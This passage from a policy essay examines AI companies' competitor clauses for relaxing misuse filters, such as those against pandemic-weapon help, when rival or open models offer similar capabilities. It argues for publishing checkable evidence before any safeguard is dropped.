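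The two mistakes also differ in how easily the developer can correct them. Keeping a useless filter deprives biologists of some help, but the developer can remove it when better evidence arrives. If the developer removes a useful filter, restoring it won't undo an attack that has already happened. For weapons that could cause a pandemic, this is a good reason to keep the filter until there is strong evidence that attackers can switch to a substitute. The reason is weaker for everyday fraud or hacking, where each attack does less harm and defenders may lose a lot from refusals.

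The worry about a race applies mainly to rivals with closed models, who can still strengthen their safeguards, and much less to open models that people have already downloaded. OpenAI's clause treats both alike. It even covers a system that a rival has developed but not released, although most attackers couldn't use it unless someone stole it.

If companies routinely drop their safeguards in response to open models, even when each decision is justified, the developer of a later open model can argue that its model adds little risk because closed models are now easy to misuse too. A company can limit this effect by relaxing only the part of a filter that an open model has made useless, and by stating what evidence would lead it to restore that part.

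A competitor clause would address both worries better if it required the company to publish its estimate of how many attackers can switch and let outsiders check it. OpenAI's conditions come closest among the company rules, but they require the company to publish only that it made the adjustment and evidence that its safeguards are still stronger than the rival's.
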